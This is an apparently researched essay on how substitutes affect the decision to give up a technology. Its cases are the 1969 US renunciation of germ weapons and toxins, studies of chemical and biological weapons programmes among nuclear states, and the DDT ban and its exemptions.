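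In October the staff of the National Security Council, where the president discusses defence and foreign policy with senior officials, wrote that lethal germ weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". They said the effects were hard to predict or control, and the weapons would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war. It would also take too long to detect an attack, strike back and wait for the enemy to fall ill. Only the point about redundancy concerns a substitute. The staff added that a germ arsenal would not help against a secret attack, because the government would probably not know who had attacked, or even that anyone had.

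Officials discussed the review on 30 October. Ronald Spiers of the State Department could imagine the United States using germs first, almost as a strategic weapon, but he thought it would also be using nuclear weapons by then. Kissinger asked why it would need germs in that case. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services), replied that it depended on how much destruction the United States wanted. He also warned that a strict nuclear arms treaty might one day leave the country facing a strong Soviet germ arsenal without a comparable weapon. His warning is a good objection to relying on any substitute that governments may later restrict too.

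By the time the Council met on 18 November, every agency except the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep only defensive research and enough offensive work to guard against surprise. Kissinger had sent Nixon a memorandum the day before, recommending this course and listing the arguments for it, including that the nuclear arsenal already deterred the strategic use of lethal germs.

General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued for keeping germ weapons as an in-kind deterrent, so that the United States could answer a germ attack with the same type of weapon. He said that a germ attack would require a massive conventional or nuclear response, and that a nuclear one risked escalation. Presumably he wanted something in between. The weapons and the means of delivering them also cost only $7 million a year. The programme's factory at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production within 30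 days, but reopening it after a closure would take two to three years. And the United States had no good way of checking what the Soviet Union was doing.

Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, doubted that retaliation with germs would work. He estimated that the disease might take two weeks to appear and that striking back might take another two. Nobody knew how far an epidemic would spread. He preferred to reply with chemical weapons rather than nuclear ones, which the usual explanation emphasises as the substitute for germ weapons.

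Laird went further and said that germ weapons had no deterrent value. Even Wheeler conceded that the Joint Chiefs felt less strongly about germ weapons than about chemical ones, and said they wanted a minimal defensive research programme. William Rogers, the secretary of state, said there was not really much disagreement.

Nixon announced his decision a week later. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) confined the germ programme to defensive research, such as immunisation, and required the defence secretary to recommend how to dispose of the stocks. The United States kept its chemical weapons to deter chemical attack and to retaliate if deterrence failed.

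Officials had also considered how easily they could reverse the decision. Kissinger's notes for the October meeting, which the State Department's historians published as *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, include the point that the country could quickly resume production if it kept its research and had the factory ready. That made renunciation less risky, but the safeguard ended in 1971, when the government handed the Pine Bluff germ factory to its health department for toxicology research.

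### What could replace a germ arsenal

Germ weapons had several possible jobs, and no single weapon could take over all of them.

| Job | Possible replacement | Main weakness of the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Killing an enemy's population in all-out war | Nuclear weapons | A future treaty might limit them |
| Deterring a germ attack on American cities | Nuclear weapons | Using them could lead to a wider nuclear war |
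| Answering a germ attack on troops | Chemical or conventional weapons | The military considered its chemical stocks inadequate |
| Making defenders ill without killing most of them, for example before a landing on an island | None that worked well | The only chemical weapon of this kind was unreliable |

The last row is a small counterexample to the claim that governments give up a weapon only when they have a replacement. Nixon renounced germs that make people ill without killing them, as well as lethal ones. Vannoy had argued for keeping the nonlethal germs, and he admitted that the chemical equivalent was not very good. But hardly anyone outside the Joint Chiefs thought it important to have a weapon that incapacitates without killing. The Council's staff believed that such weapons would help only if the United States used them first, against a poorly defended enemy that could not escalate.

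A nuclear threat can replace a threat to retaliate in kind only if the attacker believes it. Suppose a nuclear strike would do damage of 1,000 and a germ attack damage of 60, and the attacker multiplies each figure by the probability that the United States would really retaliate that way. After an attack on a city, the attacker might put the probability of a nuclear reply at 10%, for an expected damage of 100. An in-kind reply with a probability of 50% gives only 30, so the nuclear threat deters better. After an attack that makes some soldiers ill, the probability of a nuclear reply might be only 1%. The expected damage is then 10, so the in-kind threat deters better.

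Mauroni questions whether the United States would automatically have escalated to nuclear war over a smaller germ attack on its troops, simply because it had no germ weapons. DuBridge preferred a chemical reply, which is a reasonable answer. If chemical weapons could deter small attacks and nuclear weapons large ones, germ weapons added little deterrence. However, Nixon also promised never to use chemical weapons first, and it is unclear whether a chemical reply to a germ attack would have broken that promise.

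Giving up a weapon can also make the substitute work better. In the debate over chemical weapons, some officials argued that enemies would find a nuclear threat more credible if the United States had no milder way to reply. In the example, if the probability of a nuclear reply to the small attack rose from 1% to 4%, the expected damage would be 40, and the nuclear threat would again be the better deterrent. But a government that gets rid of its milder options may one day have to carry out the threat.

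### "Something better" or "never much good"

It is hard to tell whether the United States gave up germ weapons because it had good substitutes or because the weapons had never been very useful. If a germ arsenal was worth 100, and nuclear and chemical weapons could provide 95 of that value, then giving it up meant a loss of 5, with no switching cost because the other weapons already existed. The loss would also be 5 if the arsenal was worth only 5 and had no substitute. A government would make the same decision in both cases, and might well describe its reasons in similar words.

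Much of the evidence suggests that the weapons had little military value. Two of the staff's objections, unpredictability and delay, would have applied even without nuclear weapons. Vincent McRae of the White House science office told the October meeting that the military would probably not choose germ weapons except in rare circumstances. Wheeler measured the stockpile in pounds, not tons, which suggests that the armed services had never planned to rely on it.

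However, *Biological warfare*, a book review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes the programme as having "finally reached fruition" after 25 years, just when Nixon ended it. Vannoy agreed with Kissinger that germs would be highly effective against civilians. Nuclear weapons could do this job faster and more predictably. Officials who called germ weapons slow and unreliable were comparing them with other weapons they had, and a country with nothing faster might have accepted the delay. The United States began developing germ weapons before it had nuclear ones.

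Officials also heard the argument that nuclear weapons were enough to deter a chemical attack, but Nixon kept the chemical arsenal. Having nuclear weapons was therefore not sufficient to make him give up another weapon. Chemical weapons act quickly and suit a battlefield, and using them in reply would force the attacker's soldiers to wear the same cumbersome protective clothing as the Americans. Supporters also saw them as a middle option between conventional and nuclear war. Lethal germs were mainly a weapon against whole populations. This made them much more like nuclear weapons, which could therefore replace them more easily.

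Nuclear weapons cannot explain the timing of the decision, since the United States had possessed them for 24 years and had kept its germ programme throughout. Poor profits on CFCs cannot explain the timing of DuPont's change of position either, because they were also long-standing. In both cases the long-standing condition meant there was less to lose by giving up the technology, but something else prompted the decision.

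The nuclear arsenal probably mattered most in answering the fear of a Soviet advantage. Nixon gave up germ weapons without a Soviet promise to do the same or any way to check one, and the Soviet Union did keep a secret germ programme. Wheeler warned that it would be a catastrophe to be unable to respond. That warning would have been much harder to dismiss if the United States had had no other way to punish a large germ attack.

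### Public opinion, the chemical arsenal and poorer states

Public criticism is the most likely reason for the timing. Laird and Kissinger both mentioned public concern when they called for the review, and Wampler writes that the Vietnam War had fuelled criticism of the germ programme. In October, DuBridge urged that any renunciation be widely publicised to overcome what he called a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity". At the November meeting, Nixon asked for a positive public statement that would show leadership while keeping national security in mind. Afterwards he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, could not have done the same.

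Nixon (1969), in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, told reporters that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. He did not say that nuclear weapons had made germ weapons unnecessary. That omission is weak evidence about his private reasons, because a president presenting a step towards peace would hardly want to draw attention to his nuclear weapons.

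Laird also wanted to protect the chemical arsenal. At the November meeting he complained that people who opposed germ warfare went on to oppose chemical warfare too, and that the country was on the verge of losing its chemical capability. To him the chemical arsenal was more than a possible substitute for germ weapons, because protecting it was part of his reason for giving them up. Nixon's decision abolished the official term "chemical and biological warfare", and in December Laird wrote to his colleagues to complain that agencies were still using it.

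The biologist Matthew Meselson, a friend of Kissinger's from Harvard, argued that germ weapons were dangerous to the United States because they were cheap. In a Statecraft interview, *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalls visiting Fort Detrick, the Army's germ research centre, in 1963 and being told by an officer that germs would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear bombs. Meselson concluded that the United States should want strategic weapons to stay so expensive that almost nobody else could afford them. Developing germ weapons might show poorer states how to match the United States at little cost.

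By this argument, a country that already has expensive nuclear weapons can gain from a general ban on cheap germ weapons, even if it values them highly, because the ban preserves its lead. A country without nuclear weapons would lose its only affordable means of mass destruction and get no replacement. The American decision therefore does not show that poorer states would find germ weapons equally easy to give up.

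Meselson says that he made the argument to Kissinger in several papers and that it was unanswerable, but it rarely appears in the official record. In October Kissinger asked whether countries could acquire germ weapons before nuclear ones, and everyone agreed that they could. Kissinger's memorandum to Nixon does not include this point among the arguments for giving up germ weapons, though the argument may still have influenced Kissinger.

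Giving up germ weapons also had a diplomatic benefit. Britain had proposed a treaty banning them, and the United States could support the treaty only if it limited its own work to defensive research. The *Preface* to the State Department's volume of documents says the announcement was also meant to prepare the way for the Senate to ratify the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 agreement against using chemical and germ weapons in war. The Senate did not ratify it during Nixon's first term.

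### Toxins, February 1970

Nixon's November decision left unclear whether he had renounced toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. Like chemical weapons, toxins do not reproduce or spread from person to person, but at the time the only way to make the ones of military interest was to grow organisms. Officials could not agree on whether the decision covered them, and at the end of December Kissinger ordered another review.

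This case is in some ways a cleaner test of whether a substitute leads to restraint, because the existing chemical arsenal could serve the same kind of purpose as toxins without any risk of nuclear escalation. McRae told a meeting on 29 January 1970 that a commander who wanted to retaliate would choose certain chemical weapons over toxins. Vannoy replied that researchers knew little about toxins, which might turn out to be the best weapons available. American toxin stocks were so small that officials described them in their own study as providing only a "token military capability".

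The officials gave Nixon three options:

- keep the right to make toxin weapons by any method
- renounce toxins from living organisms, but keep the right to make them by chemical synthesis
- renounce all toxin weapons and do only defensive research

The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep open every method of producing toxins. DuBridge and the Defense Department preferred to keep only the option of synthetic toxins, although developing the methods to make them would take at least three to five years. The State Department and the arms control agency favoured renouncing toxins completely. They seriously doubted that the United States needed toxins in addition to its chemical weapons, and they expected that keeping them would do serious political damage. Frank Shakespeare, the head of the government's overseas information agency, also supported complete renunciation, as the clearest way to follow up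 the November announcement.

Kissinger was not convinced that toxins would be useful either, but he recommended keeping the synthetic option because the research was new and nobody knew what it might produce. He also wanted to protect the chemical arsenal, a goal that had been a reason to renounce germs three months earlier, in November. He worried that if the United States unilaterally gave up one chemical weapon, people would ask why it did not give up the rest.

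Nixon rejected the recommendation and gave up all toxin weapons, however they were made. Meselson says Kissinger later told him that the only thing that mattered to the president was a section in one of Meselson's papers on the president's authority and credibility. It quoted a newspaper editorial's question about how he could "renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism". Kissinger reportedly added that nobody cared about toxins anyway. Meselson has an obvious interest in this story and told it about half a century later, but it fits the documents, in which officials repeatedly discussed whether keeping toxins would look like a loophole in the promise Nixon had just made.

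Kissinger and DuBridge knew that nerve gas was a good substitute for toxins in retaliation, but they still wanted to keep open the possibility of a better weapon. With nerve gas available, the United States would lose less by renouncing toxins completely, and the president's credibility gave him a reason to do so. He was also giving up mostly a possibility, since the country had no significant toxin arsenal and no factory for making one.

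According to Wampler, a Senate inquiry found in 1975 that the CIA had nevertheless kept small stocks of germs and toxins in violation of the ban. The agency had earlier stockpiled germs for attempts to assassinate foreign leaders, for which nuclear weapons were no substitute.

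## Whether nuclear-armed states gave up chemical and biological weapons

In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons partly because its nuclear arsenal could serve many of the same purposes, yet it kept its chemical weapons. One government's decision cannot show whether nuclear weapons generally make chemical and biological weapons easier to forgo. Of the ten countries that have built nuclear weapons, all but Pakistan have also had chemical weapons, according to *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Poor Toulabi, 2021). Nuclear weapons have therefore not kept countries from also having chemical weapons, but they may still have discouraged new programmes or helped to end old ones.

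### Starting a programme

Horowitz and Narang (2014) made the first statistical test in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*. The title refers to a common belief that states, especially poor ones, want chemical and biological weapons as a cheap alternative to nuclear ones. For up to 187 countries between 1945 and 2000, they recorded when each country sought or had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and estimated its chance of starting a new programme in a given year. They reported the results as hazard ratios. A ratio of 2 means that countries with some feature are twice as likely to start a programme in a given year as similar countries without it, and a ratio of 0.5 means that they are half as likely.

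For countries with nuclear weapons, the hazard ratio for starting a chemical weapons programme was about 0.0000001, and the ratio for a biological programme was even lower. Horowitz and Narang concluded that nuclear weapons satisfied the demand for chemical weapons "almost entirely". But countries trying to acquire nuclear weapons were about eight times as likely as others to start a chemical programme. These results suggest that states want chemical weapons until they have nuclear ones.

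A ratio so close to zero is suspicious, because hardly anything influences governments that strongly. A model of this kind produces such a figure when one group contains no cases. Poor Toulabi traced this to Horowitz and Narang's own data, in which all the nuclear states already had chemical weapons when they acquired nuclear weapons, and most already had biological weapons. They could not start a programme they already had. Poor Toulabi calls this survivorship bias, since the countries left in the comparison were those that had not yet started a programme.

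Suppose that five of 100 countries have nuclear weapons, and that all five built chemical weapons before the bomb and keep them. Over the next 50 years, 10 of the other 95 countries start a chemical programme. At the end of that period, all five nuclear states have chemical weapons, compared with about 11% of the others. But if we count only new programmes, the rate is 0% among the nuclear states and about 11% among the rest, so the bomb seems to have removed the desire for chemical weapons.

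The data had other problems. The file behind the published results left out the chemical arsenals of France and South Africa, so both looked like nuclear states that had never wanted such weapons. Many other entries rested on vague allegations, often by American officials, that later writers repeated until they were accepted as fact. Horowitz and Narang, for example, listed Sweden as seeking chemical weapons until 1973, citing a source that described a strictly defensive programme.

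Poor Toulabi re-examined the evidence on 42 countries accused of having a chemical weapons programme and 21 accused of having a biological weapons programme. The evidence did not support many of the accusations.

| | Horowitz and Narang (1945–2000) | Poor Toulabi (1946–2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Sought chemical weapons | 33 | 17 |
| Had chemical weapons | 31 | 18 |
| Sought germ weapons | 16 | 10 |
| Had germ weapons | 11 | 6 |

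Poor Toulabi then repeated the test for the same years with the new data, and the substitution effect disappeared. The hazard ratio for nuclear states was 2.4 for starting a chemical weapons programme and 0.8 for starting a biological one. Adjusting for wealth, alliances, treaty membership and other influences changed these ratios to 1.4 and 2.0. None of the four ratios was statistically distinguishable from 1.

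This result refutes the claim that nuclear weapons remove almost all demand for chemical and biological weapons, but it does not show that a nuclear arsenal has no effect. Given the standard errors, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 9 for chemical weapons and from 0.3 to 2.6 for biological weapons. A nuclear arsenal might therefore reduce the chance of a new biological programme by 70%, or more than double it. Better data cannot remove the survivorship bias. Most nuclear states had chemical weapons first, so the estimate still depends on a handful of countries.

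One result in the reanalysis does fit the idea of substitution. Countries with a nuclear-armed ally were about 59% less likely to start a germ programme than similar countries without one, but no less likely to start a chemical programme. Nixon also distinguished between germ and chemical weapons in this way, and an ally's nuclear weapons may make germ weapons redundant just as a country's own can. But the ally may instead have discouraged such programmes. The data also include only ten germ programmes, so a few cases could change the figure.

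Many chemical and biological programmes had purposes for which nuclear weapons were useless. In the 1980s South Africa built nuclear bombs and also developed poisons for assassinating political opponents and sabotaging armed resistance. Iraq made about 130,000 chemical munitions between 1981 and 1991 and used more than 101,000 of them, at first to hold off Iran's larger army. According to Poor Toulabi, only the American and Soviet germ programmes were designed to kill on the scale of nuclear weapons and were large enough to do it. A nuclear arsenal could most plausibly have replaced these two, but while the United States gave up its programme, the Soviet Union kept its own.

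Horowitz and Narang's analysis and Poor Toulabi's both cover only the start of programmes, whereas the American decision of 1969 ended one. If a government built chemical weapons, then nuclear ones, and twenty years later scrapped the chemical weapons because the nuclear ones were enough, that would be a clear case of substitution, but neither analysis could detect it. Finding such cases requires studying how programmes ended.

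### Ending a programme

The five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty kept their chemical weapons for very different lengths of time after their first nuclear tests. The end dates in the table come from Poor Toulabi.

| Country | First nuclear test | End of chemical arsenal | Years with both | End of germ programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1997 | 52 | 1972 (renounced in 1969) |
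| Soviet Union/Russia | 1949 | After 2010 | More than 60 | After 2010 |
| Britain | 1952 | 1957 | 5 | 1956 |
| France | 1960 | 1988 | 28 | 1967 |
| China | 1964 | 1997 | Up to 33 | Unknown |

If nuclear weapons were a good enough substitute by themselves, states should have ended their chemical programmes soon after acquiring them, but only Britain did. China, India and the United States ended theirs in the year that the Chemical Weapons Convention, the global ban, took effect. South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons of its own, did so in the same year, so the treaty explains the timing much better than nuclear weapons do.

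Germ programmes ended sooner than chemical ones. France stopped its germ programme seven years after its first nuclear test, before any treaty banned germ weapons, when its budget and defence priorities changed. This lends some support to the view that nuclear weapons replace germ weapons more easily than chemical ones. However, Canada ended its germ and chemical programmes in 1969 without having a nuclear bomb. Its germ research was closely tied to the American programme, which Nixon had just shut down.

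South Africa's last white-minority government dismantled its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons within a few years of one another, rather than keeping one kind as a substitute for the others. Poor Toulabi attributes the end of the chemical and biological programmes partly to the government's wish to keep them from its successor.

### Britain, 1956–1976

Britain made more than 40,000 tons of chemical agents during the Second World War, including mustard gas and phosgene, and afterwards took over captured German bombs filled with nerve gas. In July 1956 a Cabinet committee secretly decided to abandon offensive chemical weapons. Around 1957 the government dumped the remaining stock in the Atlantic.

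James Arbuthnot, a British defence minister, told Parliament that the decision followed a "reassessment of the most effective deterrents to aggression in keeping with national financial capabilities" (Hansard, 1995). *Britain and Disarmament* (Walker, 2016), a history based on government archives, similarly attributes the end of the offensive chemical and germ programmes to economic pressures and "the nuclear programme itself".

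Walker's phrase could mean that the bomb replaced chemical weapons as the deterrent to a chemical attack, which would make it a substitute. It could also mean only that the bomb used up the money, in which case Britain would have cut chemical weapons even if the bomb could not deter a chemical attack. Arbuthnot's mention of "the most effective deterrents" suggests that the bomb was at least partly a substitute, but his answer was brief and came nearly forty years after the event. Nuclear weapons clearly contributed to the decision, but it is uncertain how much of their contribution was military and how much was financial.

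Britain had another substitute in the chemical weapons kept by its main ally, the United States. Arbuthnot said that, until there was an international ban, Britain accepted the need for "some retaliatory capability within NATO". Britain could give up its own stocks at less risk because the American stocks remained. NATO's members could not all do this at once, since at least one had to keep the weapons.

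Ministers soon changed their minds, deciding in 1963 that Britain should again have chemical weapons for retaliation. New research and intelligence contributed to the decision, as did pressure from NATO. By then Britain had also cancelled the wide range of tactical nuclear warheads that its armed services had planned. It still had strategic nuclear bombs, but these were poorly suited to retaliating for a gas attack on troops. Ministers would have had little reason to want chemical weapons back if nuclear weapons could have done everything that chemical weapons did.

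Britain never built the new arsenal, partly for economic reasons. Official guidelines quoted by The Independent acknowledged that there was "no sharp cut-off" in offensive work in 1956, and gave as an example an agreement to make 200 to 400 tons of nerve agent. *The British nerve agent debate* (King, 2019) describes thirty years of argument between politicians and defence officials, and among the armed services. The military chiefs kept asking for nerve agents until 1976. So Britain did without chemical weapons for most of this period, but many of the people responsible for its defence did not think it had an adequate substitute.

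### The United States, 1969–1997

The United States had far more nuclear weapons than Britain and kept its chemical arsenal forty years longer. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush promised to destroy the stocks, and to give up chemical weapons even for retaliation, once a global ban took effect. Governments signed that ban, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in 1993. The United States joined in 1997 and finished destroying its stocks in 2023.

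By 1991 the United States had much less to lose by giving up chemical weapons than in 1969. The Cold War was ending, and a treaty with inspections would oblige the Soviet Union to disarm too. The American stockpile was ageing, and in the 1980s British officials had remarked that Congress was reluctant to pay for new weapons. In early 1991 American and allied forces had defeated Iraq, which had a large chemical arsenal, without using chemical or nuclear weapons. By then, precise conventional weapons were a better substitute than in 1969, and a government could use them without starting a nuclear war.

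Chemical weapons may also have had little military value in the first place. Kosal (2019), in *Article Review 114*, discusses a study of the Syrian civil war that found they had limited military use and were likely to provoke a strong reaction abroad. Iraq evidently considered them useful in the 1980s, when it faced massed infantry attacks. They were probably less useful to the United States, which had many other ways to stop an army.

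### The Soviet germ programme

The Soviet Union is the clearest counterexample to the American reasoning of 1969. It had a vast nuclear arsenal but still ran the largest germ weapons programme in history, which employed 65,000 people at its peak, compared with about 3,400 in the American one. The programme developed bombs and spray systems for medium-range bombers, and may have been working on cruise missiles in the late 1980s. The Soviet government had signed the 1972 treaty banning germ weapons and continued the programme in secret. A secret weapon cannot deter anyone, so the government presumably meant to use it if war came, and a nuclear deterrent does not replace a weapon meant for use. The Soviet Union had the same substitute that helped Nixon give up germ weapons, so having nuclear weapons is not enough to make a government give up germ weapons.

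### The cost of relying on nuclear threats

In the 1980s British ministers doubted that a nuclear threat would deter a gas attack. The Herald reports that at a secret meeting in August 1984 the defence secretary, Michael Heseltine, called the lack of chemical weapons for retaliation a "major gap" in NATO's armoury and said relying on a nuclear response "lacked credibility". The military chiefs believed the only effective deterrent was "the ability to retaliate in kind", according to documents quoted by Dawn.

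A Home Office group estimated that three Soviet aircraft with chemical weapons could kill 16,350 people at Gatwick Airport or 33,350 at Southampton docks. If Heseltine doubted the nuclear threat even with attacks on this scale in mind, nuclear weapons were hardly a full substitute for chemical ones. British officials believed that the United States, with about 31,000 tons, was the only NATO member that had chemical weapons, although Poor Toulabi's data show that France had some too.

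A threat may deter an enemy even if nobody fully believes it. Before the Gulf War, American leaders warned Iraq of grave consequences if it used chemical or germ weapons, and many people took this as a hint at nuclear retaliation. Bush had privately decided against nuclear retaliation. Iraq did not use its chemical weapons on the allied forces, but nobody can be sure the threat was the reason. If Iraq had used them, Bush would have had to choose between a nuclear strike he did not want and visibly backing down from his warning.

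The danger of a nuclear threat is easy to underestimate because the threat does no harm as long as it succeeds. Suppose that a chemical attack would do harm of 20 and has a probability of 10%, so the expected harm is 2. A nuclear threat lowers the probability to 4%, but if an attack still happens, there is a 20% chance of a nuclear war that does harm of 1,000. The expected harm is now 0.04 × (20 + 0.2 × 1,000) = 8.8. The threat prevents more than half of the attacks but more than quadruples the expected harm. Under these assumptions, replacing chemical weapons with a nuclear threat would be a regrettable substitution. If the chance of nuclear war were 2%, the expected harm would be 1.6 and the threat would be worth making, so the conclusion depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure.

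Threatening a nuclear reply to a chemical attack also creates a diplomatic problem. The United States has promised not to use nuclear weapons against most countries that have none, to persuade them not to build any. The threat weakens that promise and suggests that nuclear weapons are useful for more than deterring other nuclear weapons. In 1996 the defence secretary, William Perry, said that the United States could answer a chemical attack with devastating conventional force but would not rule out a nuclear response. In 2010 the Obama administration did rule one out against non-nuclear countries that complied with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and threatened a conventional response instead. It reserved the right to reconsider if biological weapons became more dangerous. The administration evidently thought conventional weapons could replace the nuclear threat against chemical attack, but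 was less sure they could do so against biological attack.

### Arab states and Israel's nuclear weapons

For a country without nuclear weapons, a neighbour's nuclear weapons can be a reason to keep chemical ones. At a conference in Paris in January 1989, Arab governments argued that nobody should expect them to give up chemical weapons while Israel kept nuclear ones. Egypt has refused to join the Chemical Weapons Convention on similar grounds. This is the rival's advantage from the loss formula, but here it comes from a different kind of weapon, so a chemical ban that binds both sides does not remove it.

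Syria's history gives the argument some support. According to one account that Poor Toulabi cites, Israel's conventional superiority and its nuclear weapons, which Syria could not match, led President Hafez al-Assad to consider chemical and germ weapons after the 1973 war. But other accounts emphasise Syria's defeat in that war, the loss of its ally Egypt, which made peace with Israel in 1979, and the weakness of Syria's air force in Lebanon in 1982. Syria might have wanted chemical weapons even if Israel had never built a bomb. Iraqi officials were more explicit about substitution, describing their germ programme as a "stopgap measure" because nuclear weapons would take so long to develop.

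However, Poor Toulabi found that a country's income had practically no effect on its chance of starting a chemical or biological weapons programme, so poor countries in general do not seem to treat these weapons as a replacement for nuclear weapons. According to the same data, Israel has had biological weapons since 1948 and chemical weapons since 1956, and it has kept both despite having nuclear weapons.

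Arab governments have also given up chemical weapons without any reduction in Israel's nuclear arsenal. Libya agreed in 2003 to dismantle its chemical and nuclear programmes in return for an end to sanctions and better relations with the West. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, though it later used chemical weapons again. Neither government received a weapon to replace the ones it surrendered.

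## DDT and methyl bromide: bans with exemptions

A government that gives up a weapon decides only for its own armed forces, but a pesticide has thousands of users, and a substitute that protects cotton may be useless on stored sweet potatoes. Governments that banned the insecticide DDT and the soil fumigant methyl bromide therefore exempted uses that had no adequate substitute. Exemptions allow a ban to start before every user has a replacement, but someone has to decide which replacements are adequate.

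### The fall in DDT use before 1972

DDT was cheap, killed many kinds of insect and went on working long after spraying. Chemists first made it in 1874, but nobody discovered that it killed insects until 1939. The United States used it against typhus and malaria in the Second World War, and farmers took it up afterwards. According to EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975), American use peaked at about 80 million pounds (36,000 tonnes) in 1959 and was just under 12 million pounds (5,400 tonnes) by the early 1970s. Use had already fallen by about 85% when the EPA ordered an end to it in June 1972.

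EPA gives four causes for the decline in DDT use. Insects were becoming resistant, chemical companies had developed more effective pesticides, the public was worried about the environment, especially after Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring* in 1962, and the government was restricting DDT. EPA does not estimate how much each cause contributed. Resistance made DDT less useful, so only the newer pesticides are evidence that substitutes make restraint easier.

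Some of the early restrictions did depend on substitutes. The Department of Agriculture cut its own spraying of DDT from 4.9 million acres in 1957 to just over 100,000 in 1967, and after that used long-lasting pesticides only where it had no effective alternative. In 1969 it announced that it would end every use that had a safe and effective substitute and was not essential to human health. As with CFCs, the uses that were easiest to replace went first. In 1970–72, more than 80% of the DDT that Americans still used went on cotton.

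DDT's persistence made it both useful and dangerous. Half of the DDT in soil often takes ten years or more to break down, and meanwhile it builds up in animals. EPA's *DDT* (1975), a review requested by Congress, describes an experiment in which water fleas spent three days in water containing 80 parts of DDT per trillion and ended up with 112,500 times that concentration in their bodies. DDT passes from the fleas to the fish that eat them, and then to birds that eat the fish. One of DDT's breakdown products thins birds' eggshells, and many American bird populations were failing to breed.

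### The 1972 order and its cost to farmers

The EPA began cancelling the remaining uses of DDT in January 1971, after the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, took it to court. Manufacturers demanded a hearing, which lasted seven months and included 125 expert witnesses. On 14 June 1972 William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, cancelled nearly all the remaining crop uses. Exports and uses for public health and quarantine stayed legal.

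Ruckelshaus based the order on a judgement about each crop. He accepted that DDT was useful on cotton, but found that growers could generally produce satisfactory yields with methyl parathion or other means. He also found that adequate substitutes existed for most other crops, but admitted that this was not true for sweet potatoes in storage, onions, and sweet peppers under heavy attack from corn borers on the Delmarva Peninsula.

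The ban took effect only on 31 December. EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972) explains that the delay gave farmers time to switch to other pesticides in an orderly way. The main replacements could kill a careless user, so the EPA and the Department of Agriculture set up Project Safeguard to teach farmers how to handle them.

The 1975 review compared cotton growers' insecticide spending in the two years before the ban and the two years after. Spending rose by $38.3 million a year, but EPA attributed only $6.1 million of this to the loss of DDT. With extra spraying included, the ban cost about $7.75 million a year, or 2.2 cents per American. Estimates at the hearing had gone as high as $54 million.

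The cost was small nationally but fell on few people. Growers in the south-eastern states paid about $6 million of the total, or more than $600 a farm for some 10,000 farms. Whether the alternatives counted as affordable therefore depended on whether the cost was judged per farm or for the country as a whole.

These figures deserve some caution. EPA was reviewing its own decision, and no other federal agency checked the report. EPA had measured costs but had not finished studying whether cotton yields had fallen. The share of the increase it attributed to the ban also depended on an estimate of how much DDT growers would otherwise have used. Even if the true cost was twice as high, it was well below the highest forecast.

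The EPA sometimes allowed the use of DDT where no good substitute existed. In 1973 and 1974 it let farmers in Washington and Idaho use DDT against the pea leaf weevil, on condition that researchers tested other insecticides, and by 1975 it had approved alternatives. In 1974 it let the Forest Service spray DDT against an outbreak of tussock moths, after refusing earlier requests. But in 1975 it refused Louisiana's request to use 2.25 million pounds on cotton, nearly a fifth of what the country had used before the ban.

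By contrast, ELR's *Cancellation of Last Agricultural Registrations for DDT Use* (1973) reports that in April 1973 the EPA refused to allow DDT on stored sweet potatoes, ten months after finding that DDT had no adequate substitute for this use. The EPA approved a substitute between the 1972 hearing and 1975. If that came after the refusal, this was a ban without a replacement, though on a very minor use.

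### Replacements that poison the people who spray them

Most cotton growers replaced DDT with organophosphates such as methyl parathion. These chemicals break down much faster than DDT, so they do not build up in birds and fish as DDT does. They kill insects by blocking an enzyme that nerves need to work. Human nerves need the same enzyme, so a farm worker who breathes in enough of the chemical or gets enough on the skin can die. DDT's defenders argued at the time that it had a good human health record and that the alternatives were more dangerous to users.

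The evidence on how many workers the change harmed is poor. In its 1975 review, EPA found no large increase in poisonings as a result of the ban, but said the data did not allow a firm conclusion. Records of where farmers had used DDT were not detailed enough to compare the same places before and after the ban. EPA accepted that the substitutes posed some danger, and its incident records still listed methyl parathion among the pesticides most involved in human cases. To protect workers, EPA relied on training and on rules issued in 1974 about how soon they could return to a sprayed field.

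An absence of recorded poisonings is weak evidence of safety, particularly when the agency reporting it also made the decision to ban DDT. The ban moved part of the danger from wildlife to farm workers. Whether that makes it a regrettable substitution depends on the number of poisonings, for which there is no figure.

In 2025 the countries in the Stockholm Convention, a treaty against long-lasting pollutants, also agreed to eliminate chlorpyrifos, an organophosphate that studies have linked to impaired brain development in children. Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention* reports that the number of exemptions rose from seven to 22 during the negotiations.

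### DDT against malaria

The Stockholm Convention came into force in 2004 and restricts DDT to the control of insects that carry disease. A country may use it only where safe, effective and affordable alternatives are not available locally. Health workers spray it on the inside walls of houses to kill the mosquitoes that rest there. This takes far less DDT than farming. The world used 369 tonnes in 2023, about 1% of what the United States used in 1959.

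An alternative to DDT can fail on any of the three conditions. Pyrethroids, the cheapest alternative, no longer work well in much of Africa because mosquitoes have become resistant. Newer insecticides kill the resistant mosquitoes but cost more. DDT also raises safety concerns of its own. The World Health Organization (WHO) has found that spraying in some areas exposed people to worrying amounts of it, with particular concern for unborn children, breastfed babies and the sprayers.

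Van den Berg, Amwele and colleagues (2025), in *DDT*, estimate that the newest insecticides cost 2.2 to 4.3 times as much as DDT. Insecticide is only part of the cost of a spraying programme, which also includes staff and transport, so switching from DDT would raise the total cost per person by 16% to 24%.

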